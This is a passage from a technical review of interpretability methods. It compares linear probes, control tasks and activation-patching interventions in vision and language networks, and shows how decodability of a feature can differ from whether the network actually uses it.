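A control task tests how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

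They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and nearly 22 on the control. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language network than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

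With images, the random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs across photographs. If every photograph gets its own random label, every probe has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on new photographs. To check a "has stripes" probe, a researcher could give each species a random label and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe predicts them well on new photographs of the same species, the stripes probe might also be relying on recognising the species. Testing the stripes probe on species that were not in its training set would show whether it is.

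*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will help the model when transplanted into another run, and scores them by AUROC rather than accuracy. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all the activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. On average, the real probes beat the second control by 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were detecting more than position. The equivalent for photographs of individual animals would be to shuffle the labels within each animal, which works for features such as "is in the shade" that vary between pictures of the same animal.

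*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what selectivity measures. The paper's own probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe tested, though other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The random labels in a control task depend on the identity of the word, which the activations contain. This contradicts the assumption behind control tasks that activations contain nothing about the random labels, so any success must come from the probe. Similarly, a vision network that recognises individual animals very well will make random labels for those animals easy to learn, even for a linear probe.

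Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks as a baseline. A feature can pass both this control and the untrained-network control yet have no influence on the output.

### A vision transformer that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of decodability and use in a vision network. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on an empty background. Each image contained one to ten shapes, which were either squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three, with 100 images for each count. After training, the network counted correctly on every training and test image.

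Activation patching was used to test which information the network relied on. This method copies part of the activation from a run on one image into a run on another. In the basic experiment, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and the other contained only the square. Tokens were copied at one layer at a time to see whether the network's answer changed between 1 and 2.

Copying the rectangle's tokens into the one-object run changed the answer to 2, and copying the empty patches into the two-object run changed it to 1. Both interventions worked only in early layers, as one would expect if those layers represent each object separately.

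The result for the square was more surprising, because the square appears in both images and copying its token does not add or remove an object. Yet in the middle layers, copying the token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. The square's token evidently contained some information about the number of objects in the whole image.

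Copying the CLS token, which the output layer reads, changed the answer only in the last layers.

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token, using 75% of the images for training and 25% for testing:

| Token and layers | Accuracy of the probe | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object, early | Low | Adds or removes that object |
| Object, middle | Rising, but still imprecise | Moves the answer towards the other image's count |
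| Object, last | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, last | High | Changes the answer to the other image's count |

A researcher who had only the probes would have wrongly concluded that the object tokens in the last layers were important to the computation, and might have ignored the object tokens in the middle layers, even though those affected the answer.

With more objects, copying activations in the middle layers still changed the answer, but the new answer did not reliably match the number of objects in the source image. In one test, the source image had three objects and the target had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activation raised the answer from 1 to 2 at two layers, but never to 3. With four objects in the source, copying the rectangle and one square raised the answer to 3 at two layers and to 2 at the next, and had no effect in the last three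 layers. Huang and Chang tried 20 pairs of images and report that the pattern was general.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the middle-layer probes, because their task was to pick the exact count from ten possibilities, while patching only had to change the answer from one number to another. A probe trained to distinguish one object from two might have done better. Patching also copies everything in a token, so it can't identify which information in the token mattered.

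The architecture partly explains the finding about object tokens in the last layers. The output layer reads only the CLS token, so the object tokens cannot affect the answer after the last block. One or two layers earlier, they could still have affected the answer through attention, but patching them there had no effect either.

The result for the middle-layer CLS token requires more caution. In an explanation they call preliminary, Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still writing information from the object tokens into it, which would overwrite the patched information. Patching the CLS token alone would then have no lasting effect, even if the network normally used some of what it contained.

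Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) reached a similar conclusion using ordinary photographs. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, they found that 61% of the image tokens in the last block of a vision transformer pointed to the correct class more strongly than to any other, even though the output layer does not use those tokens. They also fitted probes to every token position and layer, then removed tokens from the network in order of probe score. The scores did not significantly predict which tokens affected the network's accuracy.

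### Features that the output layer underweights

Last-layer retraining finds decodable features that a network's output makes little use of, such as the kind of bird in the Waterbirds experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a more extreme test, with images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The correct label was determined by the bottom half, which showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress.

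When the two halves always matched in training, the network relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst combination of halves. Logistic regression on the network's final activations could still classify the bottom half well when it showed clothing or another pair of digits, but did poorly when it showed a car or a truck. When 1% or 5% of the training images had mismatched halves, logistic regression could classify all three kinds of bottom half almost as well as it could from a network trained without the misleading digit.

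The ten logistic regressions that Kirichenko and colleagues averaged are closely related to a bootstrap ensemble, but each one trained on the whole smallest group, which a bootstrap would resample. There were few images relative to the length of the activation vector, so each regression had an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged the regressions to use more data, but the main results don't separate the effect of averaging from that of balancing the groups.

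A higher score on the worst group doesn't mean the new layer ignores the background. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) got similar results when it repeated the Waterbirds experiment, but it questions whether retraining removes all the unwanted features. On images of skin lesions, retraining raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for malignant lesions photographed without a patch, but significantly lowered it for benign lesions without one.

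The last layer may also be the wrong one to probe. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, compared linear probes on a network's final activations with probes on earlier layers. They trained the probes on the same unbalanced images as the network and used a separate, better-balanced validation set to choose the layer. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for three CNNs.

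| Images | Original network's final activations | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA, which has several misleading cues | 20.8% | 46.0% |

When the probes could train on at most 3% of the validation set, the earlier layers were ahead by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27 on MultiCelebA. When they could train on the whole set, the advantage almost disappeared on Waterbirds (94.0% against 93.9%). The advantage was generally smaller for vision transformers.

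Uselis and Oh suggest that the final layer fits the training images too closely. In the two face datasets, the final-layer activations of test images from rare groups were unusually far from those of training images from the same group. The effect was much weaker in earlier layers. A probe on the final layer can therefore miss a feature that a probe a few layers earlier would detect.

### Ways to test whether a network uses a feature

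Researchers test use by altering an activation during the forward pass. If a is the original activation, a′ is the activation from another image and v is a probe direction, these are the most common options:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Patching everything | a′ |
| Patching one direction | a + ((a′ − a)·v)v |
| Projecting a direction out | a − (a·v)v |
| Steering | a + βv, where β sets the strength |

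Distributed alignment search (DAS) also patches one or more directions, but it learns them by gradient descent instead of taking them from a probe. It starts with random directions and adjusts them until patching changes the network's output in the way the researcher predicted. The researcher therefore needs to know what the output should be after each patch. In the counting experiment, for example, patching the number of objects should make the network report the other image's count.

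Whichever method a researcher chooses, they have to measure the network's own output. Sanghavi projected the depth direction out of the vision transformer's activations and found that the depth probe's error rose by 49% to 165%. But a linear probe scores an activation by w·a + b, so removing the component along w makes the probe output b for every patch. The error would have risen whether or not the network used depth. Testing whether the network uses depth would require checking whether its image classifications changed.

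Projecting out a direction v can also create an unusual activation, because it sets the component along v to zero. If that component is normally close to 5, this is a large change. Setting it to its average over many images instead removes the same differences between images with less disruption.

### How interventions can mislead

An altered activation may be one that no real image would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius r. The horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point and the vertical coordinate of the top point are each normal by themselves, but combining them gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle.

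Grant and colleagues found such shifts with several common methods, including mean-difference patching and DAS. A shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but it can trigger a computation that never happens on ordinary images. Measuring the distance between altered and real activations, as in the gorilla experiment, catches large shifts but may miss small ones in directions to which the network is sensitive.

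*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how an intervention can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first always equals x, the feature, but later layers ignore it. The second is always zero, though later layers would respond if it changed. The third also equals x. The output is twice the second number plus the third.

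An image without the feature (x = 0) has activation (0, 0, 0), and one with it (x = 1) has activation (1, 0, 1). A probe along (1, 1, 0) separates the two perfectly using the first number. Patching along that direction changes (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output becomes 1, as it is for an image with the feature. Both the probe and the intervention succeed, even though the feature reaches the output only through the third number on real images.

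The paper's check removes the part of the direction that later layers do not use and patches along the rest. In this example, the rest is the second number, which is zero in both images, so patching it has no effect and exposes the problem.

Another check is to compare the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to a case in a language model where patching one misleading direction reduced the measure of the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, but patching the entire component containing it produced no such decrease. This comparison isn't conclusive, because patching a direction that the original researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything. Some researchers argue that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

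Sometimes an intervention improves the answers without making the network use the image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) examines a model that answers questions about pictures. A probe could read vertical position from the model's activations with 94% accuracy, but the model answered only 58.5% of the two-way questions correctly. Altering the activations along the vertical direction raised the model's accuracy to 79%. The gain was about the same with a blank grey image, so it can't have come from information about the objects in the picture.

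Removing a direction may also damage other features, as it did in the CelebA experiments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, checked for such damage in language models that had also been trained on images. They removed the direction that separates the models' representations of text and images, then tested the models on text tasks. In one model, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on a navigation task but rose by 5.6 points on a logic task. Damage to the whole network would probably have lowered both scores.

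They also compared this direction with others that accounted for as much of the activation. Random directions alone are a weak control, because removing one usually removes almost none of the activation. Across the first eight layers, removing the chosen direction reduced spatial accuracy by 15.2 points more than logic accuracy. Removing the matched directions reduced logic accuracy by an average of 1.9 points more than spatial accuracy.

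In two other models, spatial information was decodable from the pathway for understanding images, but removing it there harmed performance broadly, not only on spatial tasks. When this happens, the information may be too entangled with other features for the intervention to test whether the network uses it.

An intervention can also miss a feature that the network does use. If two layers or groups of tokens each carry enough information about stripes, removing it from only one leaves the answer unchanged. In one of Zhang and colleagues' models, removing the direction from early or late layers harmed nearly the same tasks, which they take as a sign of redundant copies. Later layers may also rebuild the information. When Sanghavi changed the depth component in the middle of the vision transformer, 76% of the effect on the depth probe remained one layer later, but for changes in early layers,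 less than 5% remained after two layers. Patching several layers or tokens together gives a fairer test but increases the risk of unusual activations and damage to other features.

### Directions that predict well but change nothing

A probe direction can mix information that the network uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that detects true statements in a language model. They split the activation into thousands of learned components and ranked them by their alignment with the probe and by their influence on the model's answer. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing components near the top of both rankings reversed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for alignment with the probe reversed about 6%,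 and removing random components reversed 1%.

The choice of penalty can make this mismatch much worse. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compared regression probes with and without an L2 penalty on two language networks, but no vision networks. One was a small transformer that predicts the next symbol in a sequence from a simple random process. To do this well, it must track the probabilities of three hidden states, which the probes predicted. The other was Llama-2-7B, where probes predicted a person's year of birth from the activation at the end of their name.

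Emneby and colleagues changed the activations along each probe's direction and measured how far the network's output was from the correct output for the feature's new value. They used DAS as the reference because it chooses directions for their effect on the output.

| | No penalty | Ridge (L2 penalty) | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer: prediction error | 0.0001 | 0.0040 | 0.0032 |
| Small transformer: error after intervention | 0.214 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
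| Small transformer: angle to DAS | 90° | 29° | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B: prediction error | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B: error after intervention | 13.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama-2-7B: angle to DAS | 85° | 26° | 0° |

The unpenalised probes predicted best on the data they were fitted to, but changing activations along their directions had almost no effect. For Llama, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes predicted less well, but their directions were much closer to the DAS directions.

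The explanation lies in the directions along which activations hardly vary. Along each principal direction, the probe's weight is

c / (s + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activation and the target, s is the variance of the activation, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, the weight is c/s, which can be huge when s is tiny.

Suppose we have 8,000 examples and a target with variance 1. The network uses direction A, which has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target. It does not use direction B, which has variance 0.0001 and no real relationship with the target. In the sample, B will typically have a covariance of about 0.0001 with the target by chance.

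| | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| λ = 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |

The unpenalised probe points mostly along B, which is an extreme case of the difference between a filter and a pattern. In the small transformer, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight.

Interventions along such a direction do little because real activations barely vary along it. In Llama, the variance along the unpenalised direction was 0.02, so swapping that component between two people typically moves the activation by about 0.2, compared with about 2.8 along the ridge direction. Pushing much harder along the unpenalised direction might change the output, but it would produce activations that never occur naturally. Emneby and colleagues searched the 100 principal directions with the largest weights in Llama's unpenalised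 probe for any combination that would change the answer, and found none.

Testing on new examples doesn't always reveal the problem. On new names, the unpenalised Llama probe did worse than the ridge probe, with an error of 0.38 compared with 0.28. But on new sequences for the small transformer, the unpenalised probe's error was still about a tenth of the ridge probe's, because the low-variance directions contained real information that the network didn't use.

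Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty, λ, that gave the best intervention results, which favoured the ridge probes. A researcher who tuned λ for prediction might have chosen a much weaker penalty. Too strong a penalty can also be a problem, because as λ grew, the Llama probe first turned towards the DAS direction and then away from it.

Emneby and colleagues leave logistic regression for future work. An SVM may be less vulnerable than unpenalised logistic regression, because it penalises long weight vectors, and relying on low-variance directions requires a long one. Nobody seems to have tested this on a vision network.

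### Whether a bootstrap ensemble would help

Emneby and colleagues did not test bootstrap ensembles either, so we can only guess whether averaging would bring a probe closer to the directions a network uses. For unpenalised regression with more examples than dimensions, it probably would not. In the example above, direction B has a covariance of about 0.0001 in the full sample. This covariance varies between resamples, but its average over many resamples is close to the full-sample value. The average weight on B would therefore stay close to 1.1, whereas ridge reduces the weight to 0.0001.

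The small transformer is an even clearer case because the main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability. The covariance in the low-variance directions was therefore present in the whole population rather than a result of sampling noise, so averaging can't remove it.

Averaging the probes in an ensemble might help when there are fewer images than dimensions, because it could shrink the weights along low-variance directions, as it does in least-squares ensembles. If each probe is trained with an L2 penalty, the penalty also affects their average. In either case, a single probe with a well-chosen penalty might do just as well. A researcher could test this by patching a vision network along the ensemble's mean direction and along a tuned single probe's direction, then comparing the changes in the network's output.

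Resampling alone cannot show that a network uses a feature, because every probe in the ensemble is fitted only to activations and labels. Kirichenko and colleagues changed only the output layer of the Waterbirds network. An ensemble fitted to the final activations would have had the same directions, AUROC and disagreement among its members before and after the change. Yet the network's accuracy on the worst group rose by 18 points, because the new output layer used those activations differently.
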